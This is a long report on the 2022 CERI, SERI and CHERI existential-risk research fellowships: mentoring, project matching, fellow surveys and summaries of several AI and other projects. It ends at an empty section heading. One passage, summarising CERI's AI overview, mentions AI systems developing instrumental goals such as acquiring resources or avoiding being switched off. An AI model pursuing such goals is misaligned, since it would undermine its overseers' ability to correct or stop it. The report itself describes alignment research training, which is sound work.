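Will Aldred, who co-led CERI in 2022, published the fullest record of the mentors, *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022). It lists the mentors for 19 projects by 21 fellows. There were up to 27 mentors, two of them anonymous, and no named mentor appears twice. Six projects had two or three mentors. The Oxford fellowship of 2020 had 18 mentors for 27 fellows, so Cambridge had more mentors per fellow.

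Aldred did not say where the mentors worked, but the affiliations of several are known. Anders Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford's FHI, and Ivana Dusparic taught computer science at Trinity College Dublin. Matt Boyd ran his own research company in New Zealand. Lauro Langosco was still a doctoral student at Cambridge.

Others came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Three of as many as 27 mentors appear in the fellowship's group photograph. Some of the rest may have missed the photograph, but some mentors were in Dublin and New Zealand, so not every fellow living in Cambridge was in the same town as their mentor. The people fellows saw every day were the other fellows and the organisers.

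At one hour a week, a mentor would have cost CERI £400 for the summer, and 27 mentors £10,800. That is less than 3 per cent of the $509,543 that Open Philanthropy records giving to the Cambridge programme. CERI could have paid for several times as much advice, so the difficulty was more likely to be finding people with the right knowledge and a free hour each week.

### Making the match

In 2020, Stanford required students to find a mentor before applying. This gave them practice in interesting a researcher in an idea, which is useful in almost any research career, and meant that the mentor had already agreed to work with them. But a professor who agrees to supervise an undergraduate may not know much about existential risk, and a student new to the subject cannot easily tell.

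SERI admitted students from all over the world in 2021, but it is unclear who found their mentors. By 2022, its cause-area managers were matching fellows with mentors. The organisers reported that the process varied a lot between fellows and that the managers only sometimes followed fellows' project preferences.

CERI's cause-area leads also matched fellows with mentors, but they finished before the summer began. They considered what each fellow wanted to work on and what kind of mentor would be most useful to that person in the long run. Researchers who filled in CERI's form received a list of fellows with similar interests and could offer to mentor one, but were not obliged to. CERI then set up the arrangement.

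The form also asked mentors whether they had projects they would be excited to support, such as ones they had no time to do themselves or wanted research assistants for. Mentors would want the results of these projects, which gave them a reason to pay attention. But the fellow could end up doing whatever the mentor finds useful, which may not teach a beginner what they most need to learn.

CHERI's team matched fellows with mentors from its own network, based on the students' preferences. In 2021 Ozzie Gooen listed CHERI's shortage of advisers among the risks of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, CHERI's first funder. A reader asked in the comments under *Long Term Future Fund May 2021 Grant Recommendations* whether he meant mentors for the students or strategic advisers. According to the reply, he mainly meant mentors, though strategic advisers would also be useful.

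In the same report, Gooen gave SERI credit for its "senior longtermist mentors" (longtermists give great weight to the interests of future generations). A new programme in Switzerland could not offer such mentors.

CHERI does not seem to have publicly answered the worry about advisers. Nederlof's later comment on the 2022 survey dealt with recruitment and selection and did not mention mentors. CHERI did find enough mentors to run again in 2022 with a larger group. The survey of fellows provides some evidence of how well the matches between mentors and fellows worked.

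### The manager in the middle

SERI and CERI both had an intermediary between the fellow and the mentor. In 2022 SERI divided its projects into AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk, climate change, field building (bringing more people into the work) and a miscellaneous group. The manager for an area chose the fellows, found mentors for them and, in Aldred's case at least, gave feedback on their research.

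Mentors usually knew more about the topic, while managers knew what the programme wanted and could compare several projects. Most mentors in Cambridge had only one project, so managers could more easily tell whether a fellow was unusually slow or making normal progress for the third week. Managers were also the obvious people to approach if a mentor stopped answering emails.

While co-leading CERI, Aldred also led SERI's work on nuclear risk, and the two programmes overlapped for nearly seven weeks. Fellows in California and Cambridge therefore got some of their advice from the same person. This probably made the advice more consistent, but it also shows how few people were available to give it.

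CHERI's organisers did not describe a similar role in 2022. By 2024, CHERI had changed its name to Pivotal Research and was offering fellows "experienced mentors and research managers", so the Swiss team had come to see mentoring and research management as separate jobs.

### Whose idea was it?

In the joint survey, halfway through the summer of 2022, fellows divided the credit for their project idea between themselves, their mentor and anyone else, in a ratio such as 30:60:10. Nearly every SERI fellow gave themselves less than half of the credit, while most CERI fellows gave themselves more than half. Across the programmes, a clear minority said the idea came mostly from a third source.

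The programmes' procedures probably explain some of the difference. CERI accepted fellows first, then developed project ideas with them and looked for a mentor to suit the project. SERI had stopped asking for proposals that year, so its fellows could arrive without a project, and a manager or mentor had to help them find one. The answers would probably have been different a year earlier, when SERI still asked for proposals.

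The comparison is weaker than it sounds because fellows named their programme only in the last questionnaire, and only 29 people could be linked to answers in the middle one. "Nearly every SERI fellow" may therefore mean about ten people. It is also hard to split credit for an idea by percentage when it came out of several conversations, and nobody asked the mentors for their own estimates.

Still, the two arrangements teach different things. A fellow who takes on a mentor's question starts with one that an expert thinks is worth answering and can be answered. That leaves more of the summer for research and makes a result more likely. The fellow learns how to carry out a project but gets less practice in choosing one.

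Fellows who choose their own question have to find out what other people have already done, what is still open and whether ten weeks is long enough. These are the skills that doctoral students and independent researchers need most. But a fellow who takes three weeks to settle on a question has only seven left in a ten-week fellowship, or five in an eight-week one. Some fellows will also choose a poor question and realise it too late to change.

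Complete beginners are probably better off when the mentor suggests a few questions and the fellow chooses and narrows one. This shows them what a good question looks like before they have to come up with their own. CERI's preference for fellows' own ideas fits its emphasis on training over results, which Aldred repeated in 2022. SERI's practice in 2022 fits its aim of letting fellows "contribute directly to existential risk research".

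### How fellows rated their mentors

In the survey, fellows rated their mentors from 1 to 10 for usefulness and, separately, for how friendly and pleasant the meetings were. Almost all fellows found their mentor friendly. The usefulness ratings were generally good but fell into two clusters, one high and one lower.

The obvious explanation for the ratings is that some mentors helped a lot and others were pleasant but not much use. The survey's compiler suggested that the scale's wording might be responsible instead. He had meant the label for 1, "not very useful", as a polite way of saying useless, and he later called this wording a mistake.

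Two fellows whose mentors each helped a little could give different scores. One might take the label "not very useful" literally and give a 2, while the other might assume that the bottom of the scale means no help at all and give a 5. Enough answers like these could make a second cluster.

The wording could have exaggerated the gap, but it probably did not create all of it. Fellows with excellent mentors would give a 9 or 10 however the low end of the scale was labelled, so the wording affects the ratings of fellows who were somewhat disappointed, and there must have been a fair number of them for the confusion to matter. It is also unlikely that dozens of part-time mentors, found through personal contacts and a sign-up form, were all equally helpful.

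CHERI's average was slightly lower on both questions, and SERI and CERI fellows gave a disproportionate number of the perfect scores. Gooen's worry about advisers might explain the difference, but the evidence for that is thin. CHERI's ratings varied widely, and with 21 fellows, not all of whom answered, two or three bad matches would be enough to lower the average.

Distance does not explain the difference very well either, because both CHERI's and SERI's fellows were mostly remote. A smaller network of mentors is one plausible cause. Another is that CHERI deliberately admitted some people who were new to the field, and newcomers need more from a mentor. The survey results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

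### Two fellows and a question about DNA

CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes three projects that CSER researchers and affiliates mentored. One, by Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney, was about DNA synthesis screening, which companies that make DNA use to check that customers are not ordering part of a dangerous germ. DNA synthesis is getting cheaper, and small benchtop machines are starting to let laboratories make their own DNA. This speeds up work on vaccines, but it could also help someone recreate smallpox.

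Pálya and Delaney asked whether the existing guidance on screening is technically feasible. They reviewed the methods in use and under development, and compared two approaches. One checks orders against a list of known dangerous sequences. The other uses machine learning to predict what a sequence would do, which might catch dangerous sequences that aren't on any list. Lalitha Sundaram of CSER was their mentor. Aldred's record also lists a second mentor, who is missing from CSER's account.

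By December 2022, three months after the fellowship ended, the pair had produced a policy briefing and were preparing a review paper for an academic journal. CERI's £40 an hour covered only the ten weeks of the fellowship, so if Sundaram was still helping with the paper, that help was probably unpaid. A mentor with a post at a research centre may be able to give unpaid help more easily than an independent one.

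The project also had advantages that had little to do with supervision. Two people worked on it, the question was narrow, and people in the field already wanted it answered. SERI's earlier guide for applicants had used a proposal on DNA screening as its example of a project with a clear path to reducing risk.

Catherine Brewer, whose mentor was Cecil Abungu, took on more. She used case studies to predict how AI would change state surveillance over the next 15 years, assessed the harms and benefits, and asked whether technology could reduce the conflict between surveillance and privacy, any of which could fill a summer. CSER links to her symposium talk but does not mention a paper, possibly because she had not finished one by December.

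CSER's page is a news item about the centre's own mentoring, so its positive tone is to be expected. It describes the projects in some detail but not the supervision, so the page doesn't show how often the pairs met, who thought of the questions, or what mentors told fellows to change.

### What beginners got wrong

Aldred's notes fill part of this gap. As the 2022 programmes ended, he noticed that he had been telling different fellows much the same things, so he wrote down what he could remember of his feedback, most of which he had given aloud. He was writing as a manager responsible for several projects, and the notes show what he had to correct.

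Many of his comments were about who would use the research. One fellow hoped to reduce hostility between two parties, whom Aldred did not name. Aldred asked what would have to happen just before relations improved, who would have to act, and how the project would reach those people. When the fellow answered that advocacy would influence them, Aldred asked how much it would cost. He told another fellow, who was writing for a particular grantmaker, to contact that grantmaker early and ask which conclusions would help with a decision.

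In its guide for applicants, SERI had already asked who would make decisions based on the findings and how the research would reach them. Applicants who wrote a proposal had to address these questions before they started. Once SERI dropped the proposal and CERI chose people by essay, fellows could more easily leave them unaddressed until somebody read a draft.

The problem arose in more than one summer. Akash, who supervised fellows at CERI's successor in 2024, similarly advises fellows in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* (2024) to favour projects with a clear target audience, and lists the lack of one among the most common reasons research fails.

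Aldred also found that fellows tried to cover too much and kept adding to their projects. He preferred a narrow paper done well to a broad one left rough. *Frank feedback given to very junior researchers*, an earlier post about beginners in general, makes the same criticism. It adds that an ambitious question usually has many cruxes, meaning factors that could reverse the conclusion, and that beginners find only a few of them. To catch overlooked objections, Aldred suggested setting a timer for five minutes and listing counterarguments without trying to answer them yet.

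Aldred thought most junior researchers read for too long before they started writing. Writing early shows fellows where the gaps are, so they can read to fill them instead of reading a lot they never use. When one fellow had spent too long searching the literature for a definition that was not central to the paper, Aldred advised them to make up a sensible one and move on.

He made an exception for fellows who mainly wanted to learn a subject, since a lot of reading might be best for them. But he added that learning to produce useful work efficiently is also a skill.

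His most debatable advice was that fellows should state a conclusion even when they are unsure of it. He argued that by the end of the project they know more about the topic than almost any of their readers, so on average their view will move readers closer to the truth. This argument is reasonable for readers with no opinion of their own, but weaker for a specialist or an official who has worked on the problem for years. A confident conclusion from someone with ten weeks' experience could also mislead a reader who doesn't know how new the author is.

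Aldred also told fellows to say how confident they were and to put numbers on words such as "likely". This partly deals with the problem, because a reader who sees "30 per cent" at least knows how much weight to give the claim.

Some of the advice was about style, and it prepared fellows to write for effective altruists. Most CERI projects were supposed to end as a post on the EA Forum or a document for a decision-maker within the movement. Aldred wanted summaries that contained about 80 per cent of a post's value, short sentences, and links instead of a bibliography. He recommended using as models reports by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, and by Open Philanthropy, which was paying for the fellowship.

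Learning Aldred's conventions is good preparation for a job at a grantmaker or a think tank. It is less useful for an academic career, and some of the conventions would do harm there, since no journal would accept Pálya and Delaney's review without references. The pair's mentor at a university research centre could teach them academic conventions, but a fellow with a mentor outside academia might have learned only Aldred's.

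A commenter on the notes thought that junior researchers who aim for impact often choose enormous problems, get stuck and demoralised, and produce nothing. The commenter had done this, and advised beginners to write early but to choose easier, less important questions. This advice conflicts with the guide from SERI, which turned down many applicants who could not connect their project to a catastrophe. It fits better with Aldred's view that beginners can treat a first project mainly as training.

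The same commenter suggested that ordinary writing and research coaches could teach many of these lessons, leaving people like Aldred free for other work. Coaches could fix the long sentences and missing summaries, but they would be less help to the fellow who wanted to make peace between two hostile parties and had not yet worked out whom to persuade.

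## How much of the research was about AI alignment?

Most of the fellows in Cambridge in 2022 did not work on AI. Aldred's record of the closing symposium lists 19 projects, six of them on AI. Three of those six were technical research, the category that includes alignment. No other summer of the three programmes has as complete a list. The others have only some featured titles, an organiser's remark to a newspaper, or no record of the research.

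Any count of alignment research has to separate it from governance. One fellow might study EU law to work out who should be responsible for an AI system's faults, while another trains neural networks to see how they learn. Both are working on risks from AI, but only the second could be doing alignment research. CERI's organisers put both kinds of work under "AI safety", which makes the programme sound more technical than it was.

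### The Cambridge list

| Cause area, CERI 2022 | Projects | Fellows | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, technical | 3 | 3 | 16% |
| AI, governance | 3 | 3 | 16% |
| Biology | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 | 4 | 21% |
| Extreme climate change | 2 | 2 | 11% |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 3 | 16% |
| Total | 19 | 21 | |

Of the 21 fellows listed, six (29 per cent) worked on AI, and three (14 per cent) did technical AI research. Biology also had six fellows, including two pairs.

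The list covers only projects that fellows presented. CERI had 24 fellows that summer, so three are missing, and Aldred did not say why. Depending on what those three worked on, between three and six of the 24 fellows (an eighth to a quarter) did technical AI research.

Some projects outside the AI category were also about AI. Jim Buhler, whose project Aldred filed under miscellaneous, studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems. Peter Rautenbach, in the nuclear group, studied machine learning in the command of nuclear weapons. With these two, the count rises to eight of 19, or 42 per cent. Nathan Barnard's project on how "transformative technologies" affect nuclear deterrence may be a ninth, though its title doesn't mention AI. Of the three, only Buhler might have been working on how to make a system pursue its developers' aims.

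CERI had expected about ten fellows to work on AI safety. The list includes six, or seven counting Buhler. Perhaps CERI did not find ten AI applicants it liked as much as its best candidates in other subjects, or ran short of mentors. Nobody has published an explanation.

The AI work is also harder to examine than the rest. Talks are unavailable for three of the seven projects by Buhler and the AI fellows, compared with two of the other twelve.

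### Stanford, Switzerland and Oxford

The evidence from Stanford's first summer is about what students proposed. Climate change was the most popular topic, and Jeyapragasan also mentioned nuclear policy and bioengineering to The Stanford Daily. He did not mention AI in the remarks it printed. But SERI could fund only some of the proposals, so the accepted projects could have been a very different mixture, and at least one of Stanford's early projects was about AI. The menu on SERI's page for the *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* lists an archive of featured projects from 2020, but a full list has not turned up.

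The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists the titles of nine featured projects. One, a paper on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, is clearly alignment research. Another, "Learning to Give Advice from User Feedback in the Wild", sounds like machine learning. One is about how China makes AI policy, and one is about treaties to reduce the risk from "technology races", which could include a race to build AI. The other five are about bird flu, engineered microbes, ecosystems, nuclear risk in South Asia, and how to feed people if sunlight is blocked.

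Three or four of the nine featured projects were about AI, and probably two were technical. The proportions may be different for the whole cohort, because organisers choose what to feature for its quality or variety. If SERI had about 30 fellows that year, the page shows less than a third of their work.

No written list of projects by subject was found for SERI in 2022, CHERI in either year, or CERI in 2021, although CERI put its 2021 and 2022 talks on YouTube. The joint 2022 survey included a question about fellows' cause areas, but its write-up shows the answers only in a chart, without figures in the text, and about a third of the fellows did not complete the questionnaire containing that question. Any percentage for CHERI, or for the three programmes together, would be a guess.

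At Oxford's 2020 fellowship, about 13 of the 27 fellows worked on AI governance and three (11 per cent) on technical AI safety, according to the *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. Together they made up almost three fifths of the cohort, roughly twice the share working on AI in Cambridge. Oxford had mentors from OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit devoted to alignment, so a lack of technical contacts does not explain why so few fellows did technical work. Students from many disciplines can write about policy after a few weeks of reading, while technical work usually requires programming and mathematics from the first day.

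### What Cambridge asked AI applicants to work on

CERI published a short overview of each subject for applicants in 2022. The AI overview, *Introduction to the CERI Summer Research Fellowship*, starts from the possibility that machines more intelligent than people could leave humanity as the "second species", no longer making the main decisions about its own future. Keeping control might require a lot of preparation, so the organisers wanted people to begin at once.

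They described two ways a system's goals could go wrong. Its builders might fail to communicate what they intend, or the system might develop instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, because these help it achieve its other goals. CERI also invited projects on how to control or intervene in a system that had already gone wrong.

CERI's description of governance covered the economic and political conditions in which companies and states build AI, since these affect the ability and willingness to align it. It also covered malicious or misguided use of advanced AI, and how AI might interact with other dangerous technologies. Rautenbach's nuclear project fits the last of these, so by CERI's description there were four governance projects, not three.

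The overview did not set specific research questions. CERI thought too few researchers were asking what could go wrong with advanced AI, imagining solutions and breaking them into questions small enough to answer, and it left that work to the fellows. It linked to reading lists on alignment and governance for people who did not know where to start. It also promised that fellows would have colleagues to explain their coding errors to, so it clearly expected some of them to program.

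The brief was very open for a beginner, and the AI projects that came out of it had little in common. No two technical fellows in Cambridge had the same mentor or, judging by their project titles, worked on the same problem.

### Fellows ranked AI first

The joint survey asked fellows at the start and end of the summer of 2022 to rank the greatest existential risks. AI was by far the most common first choice both times, while climate change was a less common first choice by the end. The survey's compiler also calculated a score that counted lower places, giving one point for first, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. AI still came top and climate change still fell, though by less.

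The fall in climate change's ranking is less certain than the dominance of AI. Fellows may have changed their minds after a summer among people who worried more about AI than about climate change, but different people may also have answered the first and final questionnaires. The compiler could link only 25 of the 50 final responses to an answer in the first questionnaire. Fellows wrote their rankings as free text, and the compiler sometimes merged categories. He suspected that the programmes' own four headings had influenced what people wrote.

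Fewer than half of the Cambridge fellows worked on AI, even though so many fellows thought it was the greatest danger. The simplest explanation is that CERI decided roughly how many people each subject would get. There were about ten places on AI in a cohort of 20 to 30, so most fellows would have worked on something else even if all of them had ranked AI first.

The survey asked which risks were greatest, not where a particular student could do the most good. A biology student might think AI is twice as dangerous as pandemics but expect to do a project on DNA screening four times as well as one on neural networks. She could reasonably rank AI first and still spend the summer on DNA screening, especially if she saw the summer mainly as a way to learn research, as CERI did.

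Fellows also chose a subject when they applied in March or April, before most of them had met anyone else in the programme. A fellow who became convinced in August that AI was the main problem would have been foolish to drop a half-finished paper on outbreaks in West Africa. That change of mind would appear in their next job, and technical alignment was already among the careers that fellows most often said they were considering.

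The write-up does not match people's rankings to their projects, so readers can't check these explanations against individual answers or tell how many of the nuclear or biology fellows put AI first. The rankings also pool all three programmes, while the project count covers only Cambridge. The organisers' successors later concentrated on AI, which brought the work closer to the ranking.

### Learning what people want by watching them

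For most of the AI projects, only the title remains. The fullest piece of writing is by Sage Bergerson, a 2021 SERI fellow, and is about one proposed route to alignment.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns to behave in ways that score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behavior and looks for the reward function that would explain it. This is attractive for alignment because nobody can write down everything that people care about, but people reveal some of it in their choices.

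The method breaks down if the system assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with the Allais paradox, which consists of two choices between gambles:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
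| Experiment 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people choose A in the first experiment and B in the second. Yet the two experiments differ only in what happens in 89 per cent of cases, where both options pay $1 million in experiment 1 and nothing in experiment 2. Those cases should not affect the choice, because A and B pay the same in them. Someone who maximises expected value, however they value money, must choose A twice or B twice. A system that assumes people are rational will therefore look for a reward function that does not exist.

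Bergerson asked how to deal with this when the system is observing several people who also react to each other. The paper is a systematic review of existing research that compares techniques for accuracy, efficiency and realism.

Bergerson distinguished noise from bias. Suppose a system is watching a small game of football. On a rainy day everyone passes badly, which is noise because it varies randomly from match to match. A player who always prefers a nearby option to a distant one has a bias, and will shoot when a pass to a faraway teammate would have been better. More data tends to cancel out noise but not bias, so the system will still infer that the player likes shooting.

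The most successful technique for handling noise was based on maximum entropy. It assumes that the probability of a course of action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. An action worth two units more than another is about 7.4 times as likely. A system using this rule can therefore observe somebody making a mistake without concluding that they wanted the bad result.

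The review showed that the calculation is practical only for small problems, because it has to cover every possible course of events. In a simulated game in which two players balance a ball on a beam, the estimates were robust to noisy measurements when the players shared a goal, but when the players competed, the estimates deteriorated once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels, where the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise.

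Accounting for bias requires a more detailed model of how people think. One method that Bergerson reviewed estimates how many steps ahead each person reasons about the others. Its designers tested it on artificial games and on real data from drivers merging into one lane. They assumed that each driver's depth of reasoning stayed the same, but the data suggested that it rose and fell while the drivers competed to go first. They showed the method working only with two players.

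Models of several people need some assumption about how their choices fit together. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Bergerson found that it describes human behaviour poorly. It assumes that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, and it gives no way of choosing between equilibria when a game has several. More general versions did better, including the correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. Methods with repeated reasoning about other players also did better. Bergerson suggested that combining a more general equilibrium with repeated reasoning might work best.

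That last suggestion is a conjecture, because Bergerson ran no experiments for the paper. But a review was a sensible choice for ten weeks. It helped a newcomer learn the field and produced something the next student could use. How much the review helps alignment depends on whether anyone uses this method on powerful systems. Developers of today's large language models rely more on people's ratings of answers, although the raters have the same biases.

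### Neural networks that suddenly understand

In Cambridge, Lauro Langosco mentored Alexander Davies on a project titled "Exploring and characterizing surprising generalization behavior in neural networks". Generalisation is how well a network handles examples it did not see in training. The following March, Davies and Langosco published a paper on two surprising forms of generalisation with David Krueger, who was also at Cambridge. The paper very probably grew out of the fellowship, since the names and subject match.

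One of these behaviours is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples almost perfectly but for a long time does no better than chance on new ones. By the usual standards, it has only memorised the answers. Then, if training continues, it starts to get the new examples right as well. In the other, double descent, performance on new examples improves, gets worse and then improves again.

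Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that both phenomena arise because a network learns different kinds of patterns at different speeds. In their account, it finds rough rules of thumb early and the patterns that generalise more slowly. In between, it can do very well on the training examples by memorising them.

Double descent and grokking differ in how well the rules of thumb work on new examples. In double descent they work fairly well, so performance starts high, falls as memorising takes over, and recovers when the model learns the slow patterns. In grokking they are nearly useless, so performance stays near chance until the model learns the slow patterns, which then predict the answers perfectly.

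Their evidence includes a network learning modular division, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On an ordinary scale, the network's accuracy shows typical grokking. A logarithmic scale, which magnifies small values, also shows a slight double descent in the same run. The double descent is clearer in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. This is a good reason to think grokking and double descent are related, but it comes from a toy task, and the wider claim remains a hypothesis.

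Other researchers have since studied the question without settling it. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) cites the paper and explains grokking and double descent through competition between circuits, the parts of a network that do particular jobs. It also covers emergent abilities, skills that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026) offers another way of breaking down the two behaviours.

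The project's connection to alignment is indirect. Developers judge a system largely by testing it, and grokking shows that a network's behaviour on new cases can change greatly while its training score stays almost the same. Understanding when this happens would help people know how far to trust a test, though it would not tell them how to give a system the right aims. Even so, among the AI projects, this is the clearest case of a summer's work leading to a research paper that others cited.

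### Cooperation without contact

Buhler's project was called "Cooperation and conflict between AI systems in non-causal contexts", and his mentors were Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and a third who remained anonymous. The topic is not alignment in the strict sense, because two AI systems could each do exactly what their developers want and still end up in a disastrous conflict.

His talk is not available. A later post, *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, deals with the same problem and probably came out of the project. Its companion document, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, sets out the calculation.

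Alice and Bob each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and cannot influence each other. If both cooperate, each gets *a*. If both defect, each gets *d*. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets *c* and the cooperator gets *b*. The payoffs satisfy *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*, and *b* + *c* < 2*a*, so mutual cooperation gives the largest total. Whatever Bob does, Alice gets more by defecting, and the same is true for Bob. If both reason this way, each gets *d* instead of *a*.

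The argument changes if Alice's choice tells her something about Bob's. Two copies of one program, running on separate computers with no connection, will make the same decision in the same situation. Neither causes the other's choice, but if one cooperates, so will the other. The post's term for such a link is decision-entanglement. Alice then has to weigh each payoff by how likely Bob's choice is, given her own:

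- Expected value of cooperating = *a* × P(Bob cooperates, given that Alice cooperates) + *b* × P(Bob defects, given that Alice cooperates)
- Expected value of defecting = *c* × P(Bob cooperates, given that Alice defects) + *d* × P(Bob defects, given that Alice defects)

Suppose the payoffs for *c*, *a*, *d* and *b* are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Alice thinks there is a probability *e* that she and Bob are linked, so that he will do whatever she does. If they are not linked, she gives him an even chance of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3*e* + 1.5(1 − *e*), and defecting is worth *e* + 3(1 − *e*). Cooperating is better when *e* is more than three sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

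She also has to accept that this kind of evidence is a reason to act, a way of thinking called superrationality. An agent that counts only the effects its choice causes will defect even against its exact copy. So, according to the post, cooperation requires a significant credence in both decision-entanglement and superrationality.

A commenter objected that conditions cannot be neat if they use a word as vague as "significant". The example suggests that a more precise word is hard to find because the threshold changes with the payoffs. The threshold drops to a third if Alice is certain that an unlinked Bob would defect. Another, deeper doubt in the comments is that very different agents might well arrive at the same broad decision theory but are much less likely to agree on all its details. A disagreement over details could be enough to break the link.

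### The other AI projects

Tim Farrelly worked on an "empathy mechanism" for AI agents with three mentors, Ivana Dusparic, Tim Franzmeyer and Christian Schroeder de Witt. Presumably he wanted an agent to consider its effects on others as well as its own reward. That would be a technical approach to alignment and would probably involve experiments with simulated agents. The symposium record gives no method or result, so this interpretation is based only on the title.

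Pranav Gade's "Infrastructure considerations for advanced ML systems", mentored by Jeffrey Ladish, is even harder to interpret. "Infrastructure" could mean the computers that train and run a model, the software around it, or the protection of both from theft. Any of these could matter for safety, but none is alignment as such. If Gade's project does not count, only two of Cambridge's 19 listed projects were technical alignment research.

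Stanford's project on forecasting AI takeoff speeds left even less of a record. Founders Pledge mentioned it without giving an author, method or conclusion, so any later paper can't be traced. Takeoff speed matters for alignment because researchers can practise on weaker systems and correct their mistakes if a takeoff lasts many years, but may have to get the method right the first time if it lasts weeks.

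The governance projects were closer to ordinary policy research. Somsubhro Bagchi, mentored by Risto Uuk, studied Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2022. The article requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Bagchi asked how to divide that responsibility between the company that develops a large general-purpose model and the company that deploys it. This is difficult because the deployer knows what the system is for but may be unable to inspect or change the model.

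Yilin Huang, with Claire Boine, studied the history of industry-set best practices for other dangerous technologies and what it implies for governing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Catherine Brewer paid special attention to existential risk in her surveillance project, according to CSER.

Rautenbach, supervised by Haydn Belfield, combined theories of nuclear risk with research on AI safety. He concentrated on early-warning systems and other tools that advise commanders. He thought states were likely to add machine learning to these systems, and that it could directly affect decisions in a crisis. Machine learning could give commanders faster and more accurate information, but it could also worsen the old problem of false alarms in ways that people would not easily notice.

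Rautenbach recommended that states update their nuclear policies, that funders pay for more research on the subject, and that operators of early-warning systems learn the limits of the technology they use. The last is the kind of advice Aldred wanted from fellows, because it is clear who would have to act on it. The cause areas are also an imperfect measure. Rautenbach is counted as a nuclear researcher, though his project probably drew more directly on AI safety research than some of the governance projects did.

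## What did fellows say they gained?

Fellows who answered the joint survey of 2022 most valued the people they met, what they learned about research, and a better chance of an academic post. Most of them enjoyed the summer a great deal. But on average, respondents felt no more ready for a long research project at the end than at the start.

### How the survey worked

The idea for the survey came from a conversation at an effective altruism conference in London between Nederlof, CHERI's founder, and L Rudolf L, who compiled the survey and writes under that name on the EA Forum. Representatives of the three programmes suggested hypotheses to test and then agreed on a single set of questions. Sage Bergerson, the 2021 SERI fellow who reviewed research on inverse reinforcement learning, helped choose the questions. Fellows in all three programmes received the same questionnaires at the beginning,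 middle and end of the summer, and organisers set aside time for them to answer.

The programmes also ran their own feedback surveys. The joint survey made it possible to compare the programmes, but only on fellows' opinions of their own summer. Nobody asked the mentors matching questions.

Organisers worried that fellows would not be frank if their answers could identify them. Programme, cause area and gender together were often enough to single out one person, especially a woman or someone in an unpopular cause area. So each fellow made up a code from personal details, or picked a random number, to enter on every questionnaire. Only the last questionnaire asked for programme, cause area and gender. The compiler could connect an earlier answer to a programme only if the fellow also completed the last questionnaire and entered the same code.

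Many did not. Two codes also turned out to belong to more than one person, so he discarded four sets of answers.

| Group | Fellows | Share of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one questionnaire | 68 | 87% |
| Answered the last one | 50 | 64% |
| Answered the last one, with a linked answer in the middle one | 29 | 37% |
| Answered the last one, with a linked answer in the first one | 25 | 32% |
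| Answered all three | 20 | 26% |

The shares would be slightly higher if the three programmes had 73 fellows instead of 78. The figure of 68 may be a little too high, because a fellow who forgot their code and made up another could be counted twice.

These losses affect some results more than others. Ratings that fellows gave only at the end, such as skill gained, come from up to 50 people, and unhappy fellows may have been less likely to answer. For example, if those 50 rated their enjoyment 8.5 out of 10 on average and the other 28 would have averaged 6, the true average would be about 7.6, which is still good.

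Changes over the summer are harder to measure. The first and last questionnaires were answered by partly different groups of people, so comparing all the responses to each doesn't show only how individuals changed. Following the same individuals avoids this problem but leaves only 25 people, or about eight per programme if they divided evenly. In a group of eight, one person whose confidence falls from 9 to 3 lowers the average by three quarters of a point.

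L Rudolf L had been involved with CERI since September 2021, and CERI scored best on several measures. His involvement probably had little effect on the simple averages of fellows' ratings. It could have had more effect where he sorted written answers into categories himself, though he was open about his mistakes in designing the questions and reported results that did not flatter any of the programmes.

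### The people they met

At the end of the summer, fellows ticked the parts of the programme they had found most valuable. They most often chose networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. Few seem to have thought the summer would help them much in industry.

Each fellow had one point, split equally among the options they ticked. This stops people who tick everything from dominating the result, but a fellow who ticked only networking added four times as much to networking's score as one who ticked it and three other options, even though the two may have valued it equally.

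A commenter on the results suggested asking what percentage of the value came from each component. If most came from networking, organisers could reach more people by running many short retreats instead of long fellowships. L Rudolf L agreed that percentages would have been better. The ranking he had is too rough to justify such a large change, because it does not show how far ahead networking was, or whether fellows would have made the same contacts without a project to talk about.

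ERA, CERI's successor, reported a similar result in 2023. It wrote that fellows in the previous year's post-fellowship survey had overwhelmingly named networking as the most valuable part, and had also ranked "testing fit" (finding out whether the work suited them) highly. ERA did not identify the survey, so this may be CERI's own questionnaire or another report of the joint survey's results.

In 2023 many of ERA's fellows again rated contact with one another as one of the most important parts of the programme. ERA had planned to hold more networking events as the summer went on, but mostly failed to, because fellows wanted to get on with their research and guests were hard to find in August. Fellows still became friends, and sharing an office for eight weeks seems to have helped more than the events did.

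### Remote and in-person fellows

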